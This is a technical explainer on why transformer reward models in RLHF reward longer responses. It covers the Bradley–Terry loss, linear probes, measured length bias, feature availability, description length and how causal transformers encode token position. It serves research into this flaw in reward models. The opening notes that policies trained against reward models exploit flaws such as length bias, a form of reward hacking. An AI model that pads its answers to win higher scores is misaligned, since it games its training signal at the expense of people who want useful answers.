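# Why response length is an unusually available feature for transformer reward models

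## How a reward model scores a response, and what has to be explained

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number meant to estimate how good people would find the response. Developers train it on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected. The labels usually come from human raters, though some datasets take them from upvotes or from another language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then use the reward model's scores in place of raters' judgments to train a second language model, the policy, to produce responses that score well.

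A policy trained against a reward model tends to pick up flaws in the model's scores. One of the oldest known flaws is that many reward models give higher scores to responses with more tokens (words or pieces of words), even when the extra text adds nothing. It is less clear why length in particular matters so much, and any explanation has to start from how the model computes the score.

### From text to score

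Suppose a rater compares two responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" The first uses 20 tokens to explain in one sentence that air scatters blue light more strongly than red. The second makes the same point but opens with a compliment on the question and closes with a summary, for a total of 120 tokens. The rater chooses the 120-token response.

The reward model scores the two responses in separate passes. In each pass, it processes the prompt and one response as a single sequence, without access to the other response. Because it cannot compare their lengths directly, it can favor the longer response only by giving each one a score that rises with its own length. The two scores are then subtracted to compare the responses.

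Within a pass, the model first turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model). It then revises all the vectors layer by layer, 32 times over in that model. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Each layer contains a small feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately, and an attention step, which moves information between tokens. For the token at position i, attention computes a weighted average

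a_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} α_ij v_j

where v_j is a vector derived from the hidden state at position j, and the weights α_ij are positive numbers that add up to one. Real models run many such averages side by side and add the results to the old hidden state.

The condition j ≤ i makes the attention causal, meaning each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. This restriction comes from the task language models are first trained on, which Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 1*, the opening of a course on RLHF, describes as predicting the next token from the previous ones. If tokens could attend to later ones, the model could just copy the answer. Because of the restriction, if the two responses about the sky opened with the same five words, the hidden states on those tokens would be identical in both passes, whatever followed. Only the hidden state on the last token can depend on the whole response.

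Most reward models therefore take the score from there. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the default design as a small linear layer, the reward head, on top of the language model. Developers process responses in batches and fill up the shorter ones with dummy "padding" tokens, so the code first has to find where each response really ends. It then picks out the last-layer hidden state of the last non-padding token, often an end-of-sequence marker. Call this final-token state h. The score is

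r = w·h + b

as Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, write it, with w a vector of weights as long as h, and b a constant. The head multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up. It has no thresholds and no memory of earlier tokens. Whatever the score reflects, be it accuracy, tone or length, has to be present in h in a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

### The loss

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) build the reward model in the usual way, by taking a language model already trained to follow instructions and appending a linear layer with random weights w. Training then adjusts w and usually the layers underneath, so h can change too.

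What guides the adjustment is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into the probability of winning a comparison. It sets the probability that a rater picks the chosen response over the rejected one at

e^(r_chosen) / (e^(r_chosen) + e^(r_rejected)) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

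loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the two responses about the sky get equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, as the web edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. The constant b and anything else that both responses share cancel, leaving w·(h_chosen − h_rejected). Adding 5 points to every response to the sky question and subtracting 3 from every response to some other question would not change the loss. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) states the general point that comparisons fix the reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt alone.

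The arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores affects any measure of length bias that uses a correlation between score and length pooled over many prompts. A prompt that invites long answers and has a high offset will raise the pooled correlation, though the loss depends on neither fact. The correlation among several responses to the same prompt doesn't include these offsets.

### What a linear probe is

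Researchers use a linear probe to test whether a hidden state contains some property. For length, they run many responses through the model, store the final-token state h of each, and fit a linear regression that predicts the number of tokens from h: predicted length = p·h + c. They then test the regression on responses that were not used to fit it. If the predictions are good, length is linearly decodable from h, to the accuracy measured in that test.

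A probe can also be a direction instead of a regression. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and had a language model make them wordier, from 171 words on average to 477. They averaged the final-token states of the wordy versions, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and scaled the result to length one. That gives the direction in which h moves when a solution gets longer. (Rewriting for verbosity changes style as well as the token count, so the direction need not be a pure measure of length.)

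The probe and the reward head each compute a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant. So if a probe can recover length from the final-token state, some setting of w would turn the reward model into a token counter without changing any layer below the head.

That some setting would do it does not mean training found it. Let u be a direction of unit length along which h tracks response length, and split h into its part along u and the remainder h⊥. Then

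r = (w·u)(u·h) + w·h⊥ + b

A probe measures how closely u·h follows the token count, which is a property of the hidden states. The size and sign of w·u depend on the reward head. A network could represent length perfectly and still have w·u = 0, in which case length along this direction would not affect the score. Length can lie along several directions at once, so h⊥ may carry some of it too. A good probe result is therefore necessary, but far from sufficient, to show that length bias comes from easy access to length.

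### The bias

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) defines length bias as a tendency to score long responses above shorter ones that are at least as informative. The best-known early evidence comes from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with labels from upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues in which a language model was instructed to write both the better and the worse responses). For each prompt, they sampled eight responses and correlated score with length. They also trained reward models on length-balanced data, discarding pairs until the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter at each length difference.

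| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Within-prompt correlation of score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| The same after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| The same after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

The labels only mildly favour the longer response, but the scores correlate strongly with length. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) call this an amplification in *Patterning in Practice*, a term that needs some care because the label preference and the correlation are on different scales. A correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes along with length, and it can be high simply because the model has learned little else. That seems to explain much of the correlation on WebGPT, where the correlation is highest, the label preference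 is weakest, and balancing reduces accuracy almost to chance.

Recent evidence is more mixed. Fein and colleagues tested whether five reward models, four of them near the top of the public rankings, score a correct solution above an incorrect one, and whether making the correct solution wordier changes the result. It changed the result for all five models, improving accuracy for an older one built on DeBERTa and reducing it for several of the newer ones.

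### Three explanations that predict the same thing

There are three candidate explanations for the length bias. The first is that the model learns it from the labels, because raters prefer longer responses somewhat more often than not, whether for good reasons (more information) or bad ones. The second is that length is easy to extract. A transformer already has it in its hidden states, and training uses available features before it builds more elaborate ones. Chen and colleagues offer both explanations in the same paper, blaming the raters' taste for long responses and also noting that spurious rewards go with "patterns that are easy to identify". The third is that "prefer the longer one" is a short rule, and learning may favour rules with short descriptions. It can be written as a line of code, which nobody can do for "prefer the more helpful one". This differs from the second explanation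 because ease of extraction depends on the particular network, while the shortness of a rule depends on the language it is written in. For example, "prefer the response with an odd number of tokens" is about as short, but nothing guarantees that a transformer finds it equally easy.

Finding that a reward model scores longer responses higher doesn't help us choose between the three explanations, because all three predict it. A larger sample or a sharper test of the same kind wouldn't help either. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents each response in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. The model scored the correct response above the incorrect one 87.6% of the time when the correct response was longer or more heavily formatted, 70.6% when the styles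 matched, and 42.4% when the incorrect response was longer or more heavily formatted. This is good evidence that the scores depend on style, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from that of Markdown or show why the scores depend on style. Wang and colleagues attribute the defect jointly to the training data, where surface cues do predict the label, and to a learning process that exploits those cues.

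It is also hard to establish that the model responds to length in the first place, because longer responses usually contain more. Kim and colleagues argue that since content and length vary together in natural text, ordinary preference pairs cannot isolate the effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues similarly argue that many reward functions fit the same preferences, so a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one. Kim and colleagues propose rewriting a response at a different length while keeping its meaning fixed, then checking whether the model's ranking flips. If the meaning does stay fixed, a flip shows that length changed the score. It remains unclear whether the model learned to rely on length because the preference labels were skewed by length, because its hidden states made length easy to use, or because training favored simple rules.

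Changing the training data is more informative, as the balancing experiment shows. After balancing, the labels no longer favoured longer responses, so they gave no direct reason to reward length. The correlation between length and reward vanished on WebGPT and Stack, which favours the label explanation, but it hardly changed on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspected that models remain vulnerable to "easy" features such as length even after balancing. A short-rule account would fit the RLCD result just as well, as would some other feature that correlates with length in RLCD and that balancing did not remove.

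### Both signs

Those newer models that penalise verbosity rule out the simplest version of every explanation. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for wordy responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overshoot so far that a model scores a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one.

If length is easy to read from the hidden state, a reward model can penalize it as easily as reward it, because the same u·h enters the score and only the sign of w·u differs. "Prefer the shorter one" is also as short a rule as "prefer the longer one". So neither ease of extraction nor the shortness of the rule can explain the direction of the bias, which has to come from the training data or from preferences the language model already had. Those two properties could still explain the size of the effect, that is, why a modest lean in the data, in either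 direction, should produce a marked dependence on length rather than on something else.

The relation between length and score can also change sign between tasks for the same reward model. Skywork-Llama-8B is one of the newer models that Fein and colleagues class as overcorrected on the mathematics problems. But on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark that also covers chat and safety, its scores rise with length, with a rank correlation of 0.27. This correlation pools responses to many prompts, and the longer responses may be better, so it is weak evidence of a bias towards length. Even so, a length penalty measured on one kind of task may not hold on another.

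## Predictivity, availability and description length

Length bias could arise because length is easy to extract or because the rule "prefer the longer one" is short. These are rival explanations only if a feature can have one property without the other. Both properties differ from predictivity, which is how often raters choose the longer response. Predictivity is a property of the labels and stays the same whatever network is trained on them.

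### Predictivity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, define predictivity for artificial datasets in which each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two underlying features. Each feature has a value z whose sign tends to match the label, and its predictivity is the probability of a match:

ρ = Pr(y = sign(z))

On its own, a feature with ρ = 0.5 predicts the label no better than chance, and one with ρ = 1 always predicts it correctly. In these datasets, z follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean +μ or −μ, depending on the label, so choosing ρ fixes μ. A predictivity of 0.9 requires μ = 1.28.

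The definition also applies to preference pairs. For responses A and B, z is the number of tokens in A minus the number in B, and y is +1 if the rater chose A. Excluding ties, ρ is the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer. This share is between 56% and 63% in the three datasets of Singhal and colleagues. If length differences followed a normal distribution, WebGPT's 55.7% would correspond to μ = 0.14, so the chosen response would be longer by only about a seventh of a standard deviation on average.

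Because ρ uses only the sign of z, a pair that differs by 3 tokens counts as much as one that differs by 300. Raters who ignored small differences but nearly always chose a much longer response could still produce a ρ of 0.56. Low predictivity therefore doesn't rule out a strong length signal in some pairs.

### Availability

Hermann and colleagues use "availability" to mean whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than the feature's statistics alone would predict. With their artificial data, they can calculate the excess reliance exactly. They work out the best possible classifier, measure how much more its decisions follow one feature than the other, and subtract the result from the same measurement on the trained network. Nobody can do this subtraction for real preference data, because nobody knows how much the best possible reward model would rely on length. It would probably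 rely on length to some extent, since longer answers often contain more.

To vary availability, they control how z enters the input. The network receives a vector of 100 numbers instead of z itself. Each feature gets a random direction q of unit length in that space, and its value becomes a vector along it:

e = α q z

The factor α is the feature's amplification. The vector e then passes through η random layers, where η is the feature's nesting. Each layer mixes the vector's entries and applies tanh, a function that squashes large values. The input is the sum of the two features' vectors.

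With η = 0 the feature can be read directly along q, and each further layer adds a distortion that the network has to undo. Amplification covers redundancy as well as magnitude, since copying a feature into many input coordinates also lengthens its vector. Only the ratio of the two features' amplifications matters. If it is high enough, a network can learn to rely more on the less predictive feature, which is why this is relevant to response length.

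In a reward model, the natural place to look for both quantities is the final-token state h, because the reward head reads nothing else. Suppose an increase of one standard deviation in length moves h by α along the direction u. The score then contains the term (w·u)αz. For a preference pair with length difference Δz, the gradient of the loss with respect to w·u is proportional to αΔz, and any change in w·u reaches the score through another factor of α. One step of plain gradient descent therefore changes the weight of length in the score in proportion to α². If length moved h a tenth as far, the head would learn to use it a hundred times more slowly. A linear probe without regularization would be just as accurate as before, because its coefficient would simply be ten times larger. So a good probe result shows that length has little nesting in h, but not that it has much amplification. (The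 Adam optimizer, which most developers use, rescales its steps and weakens the dependence on α.)

Real data come without a known α or η. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, propose a measure that needs neither. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a table Θ with an entry for every two training examples that records how far a small training step on one of them would move the network's output on the other. If g lists the labels, +1 or −1, that a feature assigns to the examples, the feature's availability is

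A = gᵀΘg / (‖g‖² ‖Θ‖)

where ‖Θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is high when training on one example helps with the others that share its label, so that the network learns g quickly. Applied to a pretrained image network and 500 photographs at a time, the measure gave higher values to shortcut labels than to the true ones. Lim and colleagues had found those shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions, however. The result shows that labels the network had come to prefer were highly available, which is weaker than picking them out in advance. With g marking which of two responses is longer, the same calculation would work for a reward model.

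### Description length

The standard definition of a rule's description length is its Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. Choose a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program. The complexity of a rule f is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U compute it:

K_U(f) = min { length(p) : U running p computes f }

No general procedure can find this minimum, but any working program gives an upper bound. In Python, `len(a)>len(b)` tests whether response a is longer than response b in 13 characters, or 104 bits at 8 bits each. The test `len(a)%2>len(b)%2`, which ranks a response with an odd number of tokens above one with an even number, has 17 characters. The definition does not count running time or the difficulty of finding the program.

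The choice of computer matters up to a constant. For any two universal computers U and V there is a number c such that, for every rule f,

|K_U(f) − K_V(f)| ≤ c

This is because a program for V also runs on U if an interpreter for V precedes it, and c is roughly the length of the longer of the two interpreters. The constant hardly matters for objects of many millions of bits, but it may be far larger than two rules of about a hundred bits, so a change of computer can reverse which rule is shorter. For example, one could build a computer with a one-bit instruction for "prefer the more helpful response".

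A short rule also has to fit the data. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, combines the two demands. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarizes it as the idea that the shortest description of the data provides the best explanation. In its simplest form, the description has two parts:

total length = bits for the rule + bits for the labels, given the rule

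If a rule gives the right label with probability ρ, the second part takes −ρ log₂ ρ − (1−ρ) log₂(1−ρ) bits per pair, compared with 1 bit without any rule. For 10,000 preference pairs, "the longer response wins" saves 94 bits at WebGPT's predictivity, 268 at Stack's and 501 at RLCD's. The Python version of the rule is 104 bits long, which is more than it saves on WebGPT, but a version in a terser language could be shorter than the saving.

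By the same arithmetic, a rule with a longer description can beat the length rule if it is accurate enough. Suppose some rule about quality matched 75% of the labels. On 10,000 pairs it would save 1,887 bits, so it would beat the length rule on WebGPT unless its description was about 1,800 bits longer. With a million pairs, its description could be about 179,000 bits longer and it would still win. If description length in this sense fully explained why reward models rely on length, they should rely less on length as the number of pairs grows, provided a more accurate rule exists.

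### Code length from a probe

Neural networks aren't written as short programs, so researchers estimate description length by other means. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, use a probe to send labels. A sender has the hidden states and labels of n examples, a receiver has only the hidden states, and the sender tries to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe reduces the number of bits needed, because a label to which it gives high probability takes few bits to send.

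In the prequential or online version, sender and receiver first agree on a type of probe, its starting weights and its training procedure. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without any help, at log₂ m bits each if there are m possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses it to encode the next block, up to label t₂. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats until the last block ends at t_S = n. The total is

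L_online = t₁ log₂ m − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_{θ_i}(y_{t_i+1 : t_{i+1}} | h_{t_i+1 : t_{i+1}})

where θ_i stands for the probe's weights after training on the first t_i labels, and p is the probability it gives to the labels of the next block.

Suppose we want to transmit whether each of 1,000 responses is longer than average. Sending the answers directly takes 1,000 bits. If a probe is no better than guessing until it has trained on 100 examples, and then gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 each time, the first 100 answers take 100 bits and the other 900 take 0.0145 bits each, for a total of 113 bits. If the probe is no better than guessing until it has trained on 500 examples, the total is 507 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but their code lengths differ because code length also reflects how much data a probe needs to reach that accuracy.

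Voita and Titov show why that matters with ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to recover each word's part of speech and, for comparison, a tag they had assigned at random to each word type. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe for the random tags was more accurate (96.3% against 93.7%), since a large enough probe can memorize a list of words. But the random tags had the longer code length, at 302,000 bits against 173,000 for the parts of speech. A second method, a variational code that explicitly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, agreed with the first.

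### Cases that pull the notions apart

Parity is the standard example of a rule that is easy to state and hard to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) uses strings of d bits, each labeled by whether a hidden subset of k bits contains an odd number of ones. This is k-parity, with k set to half of d, rounded up. For d = 20, there are 184,756 possible subsets of ten bits, so 17.5 bits of information are enough to identify the right one. But a learner who knows nine of the ten relevant bits of a random string still can't predict the label better than chance. No partial solution lowers the loss, so gradient descent has almost no signal to follow.

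A majority vote over the same ten bits has nearly the same description length, because its description also has to name the subset and needs perhaps a few more or fewer bits to say what to do with it. But the majority rule is far more available, because each relevant bit is correlated with the label by itself and a network can improve step by step.

Availability can also differ between networks when the rule stays the same. Paren finds that transformers cope better with noisy labels than simple feed-forward networks do, but have more trouble with large parities. (The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison isn't a clean test of architecture.)

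Within the family of parities, description length and difficulty rise together. Naming the subset takes nearly d bits, and Paren uses d as the scale of availability. Paren lists rival definitions of simplicity, including low Kolmogorov complexity and ease of linear probing, and predicts that they will be highly correlated except for carefully constructed functions. That seems reasonable, but it makes length bias harder to explain from ordinary data, because the features that are easy to extract will mostly be short to describe as well.

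The parity of the token count is more closely related to length. Written in Python as a rule for preference pairs, it is four characters longer than "prefer the longer one", though it gives a tie whenever both counts are odd or both are even. If h represents the token count along a single direction, the reward head can use the count immediately but cannot compute parity from it, because a weighted sum rises or falls steadily while parity flips at every token. Starting from the count alone, one hidden layer of threshold-linear units would need roughly one unit per flip, or about 500 for responses of up to 500 tokens. A deeper network could use fewer. It is still an assumption that this parity is hard for transformers to compute. The theorems on parity concern strings of bits, and if a network's handling of positions happened to distinguish odd from even tokens, parity would be readily available.

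Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured a similar gap in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten numbers and computed the online code length of several features. "The sequence contains a 1" had a code length of 290 bits. "The first number equals the last", which is hardly longer to state, took about 398,000 bits on a training set of 200,000 sequences. Sending the labels directly would have taken fewer bits, because the network overfitted the small early blocks and then made confident mistakes on later ones.

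A style has the opposite combination. Describing the tone of a polite customer-service letter precisely enough for a program to recognize it would take pages. A language model trained on millions of such letters may already represent the tone, in which case a few examples would be enough to pick it out. Grammatical rules such as subject–verb agreement are also hard to program, because the subject can be far from its verb. Lovering and colleagues estimated the description lengths of such rules at 93 to 443 bits with the pretrained transformer BERT and 946 to 5,872 bits with a recurrent network whose only pretrained part was its word vectors.

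They also measured surface cues, including sentence length. For each cue, the network had to learn to tell ungrammatical sentences with it from ungrammatical sentences without it. The table gives BERT's code lengths, in bits, on three sets of artificial sentences, which cover clauses with a gap ("I know what you recognized"), words like "ever" that need a negation, and agreement in sentences with nested phrases.

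| Cue | Clauses with a gap | Words like "ever" | Nested agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer sentence | 28 | 78 | 94 |
| Particular words | 297 | 46 | 12 |
| Singular nouns | 3,421 | 15 | 168 |
| Tense | 159 | 14 | not used |

Sentence length has a low description length in all three sets, but it has the lowest of any cue only in the first. In the second, it has the highest of the four cues. The sentences are short and come from templates, so the figures may not carry over to responses of several hundred tokens. They are still evidence against assuming that length is always the easiest feature for a transformer to learn.

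### Which machine?

Lovering and colleagues obtained these code lengths by training all the weights of the pretrained network. In the coding game, sender and receiver both start with a copy of BERT. A short code then means that BERT learns to detect the feature from few examples, which is close to what Hermann and colleagues mean by availability.

Others use code length in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) calls a feature extractable if the model represents it simply and can therefore detect it easily, and measures this by code length. *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of text-retrieval models, divides the code length for sending the labels directly by L_online and calls the ratio extractability. Lovering's and Cruz's groups both report that fine-tuned networks tend to use features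 with short codes. This is evidence about availability, but it doesn't show whether networks favor rules that are short in Python.

If the reference machine for description length is the pretrained network, "length has a short description" and "length is easy for this network to extract" are nearly the same claim, and no experiment could support one over the other. They are competing explanations only if the machine is fixed independently of the network.

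There is a good case for measuring description length relative to the pretrained network. Every code length depends on a choice of machine or model class, even if the name *minimum description length* suggests otherwise. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) defines the complexity of a dataset as the shortest code achievable with models from a stated class. Reward training starts from a pretrained network, so a class built around that network is the natural choice. For example, the length of the variational code includes a term for the distance between the final weights and a prior distribution agreed on by sender and receiver. If the prior is centered on the pretrained weights, this term measures how far training has to move them. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) has a similar idea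 in its title, and Lovering and colleagues likewise treat probes as measures of what a pretrained network is inclined to learn, though they note that they haven't shown the relation to be causal.

This choice also weakens the intuition that made the short-rule explanation attractive, that no line of code could express "prefer the more helpful response". An 8-billion-parameter network stored at 16 bits per parameter is a 128-billion-bit library that does not count toward a program's length. A short program could prompt the network to choose the more helpful of two responses. Its answer might be poor, but length would no longer have an obvious advantage over helpfulness as the shorter rule.

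The case for using a fixed machine is that the short-rule explanation then makes a testable prediction. On a fixed machine, "prefer the longer one" has the same description length for every reward model. Changing how a transformer represents positions could make length harder to extract without making the rule any longer, and the short-rule explanation would then predict no change in reliance on it. Such a measure might also matter for a theoretical reason. Paren cites work by Scimeca and colleagues and by Mingard and colleagues that describes neural networks as biased towards functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, partly because so many weight settings implement simple functions. A network with random weights is then likely to start near a simple function. This reasoning applies less clearly to reward models, which start from pretrained weights, a tiny and unusual region of the space.

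An untrained transformer of the same architecture is a possible compromise as the reference machine. It excludes whatever the model learned from text but keeps causal attention and the handling of positions. But if length were already easy to extract from such a network, length would also have a short code there, and the two explanations would again overlap on the point in dispute. A programming language is therefore the better reference machine for comparing them, although it is arbitrary, and code lengths obtained through a network should count as evidence on availability.

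### Where length falls

Only the predictivity of length has been measured directly in preference data, and it is low in the datasets of Singhal and colleagues. It will differ in other datasets, and will be below 50% where developers have filtered out wordy responses.

It is safe to assume that the length rule has a short description. The 104 bits of the Python comparison are an upper bound in one language, and no reasonable language would make the rule long. The short-rule explanation depends mainly on the assumption that the competing rules are much longer. For "prefer the more helpful response", there is no description-length figure on any fixed machine and no agreed statement of the rule.

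The evidence that response length is highly available is indirect. Sentence length in BERT has code lengths of 28 to 94 bits, but these come from artificial sentences and a network that, unlike most current reward models, lets each token attend to later ones. The way a causal transformer handles positions makes it plausible that a response's token count has low nesting, but establishing this requires probing the final-token state. High amplification is a separate assumption that even a perfect linear probe would not confirm.

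## How a transformer comes to know how many tokens it has read

A reward head can use response length only if the final token's hidden state contains information about it. The text of a response does not include its length, and attention only computes averages. An average of 10 vectors can be the same as an average of 1,000, so the number of tokens has to get into the hidden states some other way.

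There are up to three ways in a causal transformer. The designers may add a vector to each token that depends on its position, or they may make the attention weights depend on the distance between tokens. The third is the causal mask, which hides later tokens and so gives the token at position m exactly m tokens to average over. (Position is the relevant quantity because the position of the last token is the length of the prompt and response together.)

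The formula for the attention weights makes these easier to follow. The network derives a query vector q_i from the hidden state at position i, and a key vector k_j from each hidden state it attends to. Their product is a score, s_ij = q_i·k_j, which models also rescale by a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into the weights:

α_ij = e^(s_ij) / Σ_{n ≤ i} e^(s_in)

Without a mask, the sum would run over the whole sequence. If there were no position encoding either, the word "bites" would receive the same average in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

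### Position vectors added to the tokens

The most direct method is to add a position vector p_j to the vector e_j that stands for the word:

h_j = e_j + p_j

GPT-3 learned a table of position vectors, one per position, along with its other weights. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that such a table has no vectors for positions beyond the training range, which fixes the maximum input length.

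Here position is in the hidden state from the start, often in a form that a linear probe can read. If no position vector p_j is a linear combination of the others, which requires at least as many entries as positions, some weighted sum of the entries of p_j equals j at every position. The original 2017 transformer used fixed sine and cosine waves of many frequencies instead of a learned table. Its slowest sine wave is sin(j/10,000), which is 0.0100 at position 100 and 0.0998 at position 1,000, so that entry is almost exactly proportional to position over this range. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, position has hardly any nesting in this entry but little amplification, because the entry is small compared with the faster waves, which swing between −1 and 1.

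*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) probes versions of NeoBERT, a bidirectional network in which every token attends to every other, for token position on sequences of up to 512 tokens. In the version with added position vectors, the probe explained 99% of the variance in position in the first two layers but less than 35% in the last. The drop matters for reward models because the reward head reads the last layer. However, the paper attributes it at least partly to NeoBERT's training task of filling in masked words, which differs from the task used to train causal language models.

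### Rotary embeddings

Llama, Qwen and Mistral, three families of open models, don't add position vectors. They use rotary position embeddings, which affect only the scores. In two dimensions, a rotary embedding turns the query at position i through the angle iθ and the key at position j through the angle jθ. The product of two vectors depends on their lengths and on the angle between them, so only the difference between the two rotations matters:

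(R_i q)·(R_j k) = q·(R_{j−i} k)

where R_i is the rotation through iθ. A real attention head splits its vectors into many pairs of entries and rotates each pair at its own rate. A query at position 50 and a key at position 47 get the same score as the same query and key at positions 1,050 and 1,047.

What this adds is information about relative position. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that a single head without position encodings cannot always pick out the previous token. If the same word occurs twice, both occurrences have the same key in the first layer and receive equal weight. A rotary head can tell them apart by distance. (The proof covers one head in isolation, and several layers together may manage without rotation.)

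Rotary embeddings do not rotate the hidden states or the value vectors that attention averages, so they add no absolute position to either. In the rotary version of NeoBERT, the probe for absolute position explained between 6% and 32% of the variance, depending on the layer. NeoBERT has no causal mask, so this range roughly reflects how much information about absolute position rotary embeddings provide by themselves. If causal models with rotary embeddings represent position much better than that, the mask is the obvious candidate explanation.

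### Counting with the mask

Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a causal transformer without position encoding can recover absolute position in its first layer. Their proof is a short construction with hand-chosen weights.

They reserve three entries of every token's vector. The first entry is always 1. The second is 1 for the special marker that opens every sequence and 0 for all other tokens. The third is empty. One attention head computes its keys from the first entry alone, so all keys are the same and a query gives every token the same score. At position m, the softmax then has m equal terms, and each token gets weight 1/m. The head takes its values from the second entry, so the opening marker contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0. The weighted average is

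(1/m)·1 + (1/m)·0 + … + (1/m)·0 = 1/m

and the head writes it into the third entry. The hidden state at position m now contains the number 1/m, whatever the text says.

The signal 1/m encodes the token count m, but in a form that is awkward for a linear probe or a reward head to use. Moving from m = 100 to m = 200 lowers the signal from 0.01 to 0.005. Moving from m = 1,000 to m = 1,100 lowers it by about 0.00009, a change 55 times smaller for the same hundred tokens. A straight line fitted to predict m from 1/m over positions 1 to 1,000 explains only 6% of the variance in m, because the first few positions take up nearly the whole range of the signal. Over positions 100 to 1,000, the same kind of fit explains 71%. Later layers therefore have to transform the signal to make it linear in m, and how much this matters depends on the range of lengths.

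Converting 1/m to m takes few units. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' proof, the feed-forward network after the attention step does this with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Sums of these units form a chain of straight pieces. Six pieces, with breaks at 100, 150, 225 and so on, are enough to recover m to within about 4% between 100 and 1,000. But the slopes rise from 15,000 on the first piece to over 750,000 on the last, which magnifies noise. An error of 0.0001 in the signal shifts the estimate by about 1 token near position 100 and by about 100 tokens near position 1,000. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) makes the related point that telling neighboring positions apart from 1/m requires weights that grow rapidly with m, so this signal is weaker than an added position vector.

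Ranking responses by length is easier than estimating m. The signal 1/m falls with every token, so a reward head that gave it a negative weight would score a longer response above a shorter one, other things being equal. But unless the signal were transformed first, the score would rise far more between 100 and 200 tokens than between 1,000 and 1,100.

### The count in an untrained network

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but real networks may not have anything like them. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) found that random weights are enough for a version of the count. They fed an untrained transformer without position encodings sequences of 512 random vectors in place of words. Each vector had d = 768 entries, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation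 σ = 0.02.

Random weights of this size make all the scores close to zero. Every e^(s_ij) is then close to 1, and each head attends almost uniformly, as in the hand-built construction. The attention output at position m is therefore close to an average of m independent random vectors, multiplied by further random weights. The variance of an average of m independent values is proportional to 1/m. Chi and colleagues work out the remaining factors and find that each entry of the output has mean 0 and variance

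d²σ⁴ / m

With their settings, the variance of the attention output is 0.094 at the first position, 0.00094 at the hundredth and 0.00018 at the last. The network then adds the token's own input vector, whose variance is σ² = 0.0004 at every position. Beyond about position 236, the input vector therefore varies more than the attention output, and differences between positions become hard to detect.

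Chi and colleagues show that this cue generally survives layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size and so might remove a cue that consists only of size. The cue survives because the mixture of input vector and attention output changes with m, and changes differently for different entries.

If every entry of the attention output has mean 0 at every position, so does any weighted sum of the entries, and only the spread of that sum shrinks as m grows. A linear regression therefore can't predict position from the attention output. A ReLU layer can turn the change in spread into a change in the mean, because setting negative values to zero makes the average output larger when the inputs are more spread out. Chi and colleagues' probe was a two-layer classifier with a ReLU between the layers. It did better than always guessing the middle position, which gives an average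 error of 128, and it improved as they added transformer layers. This shows that a nonlinear probe can decode position from an untrained network, but doesn't establish that a linear one can.

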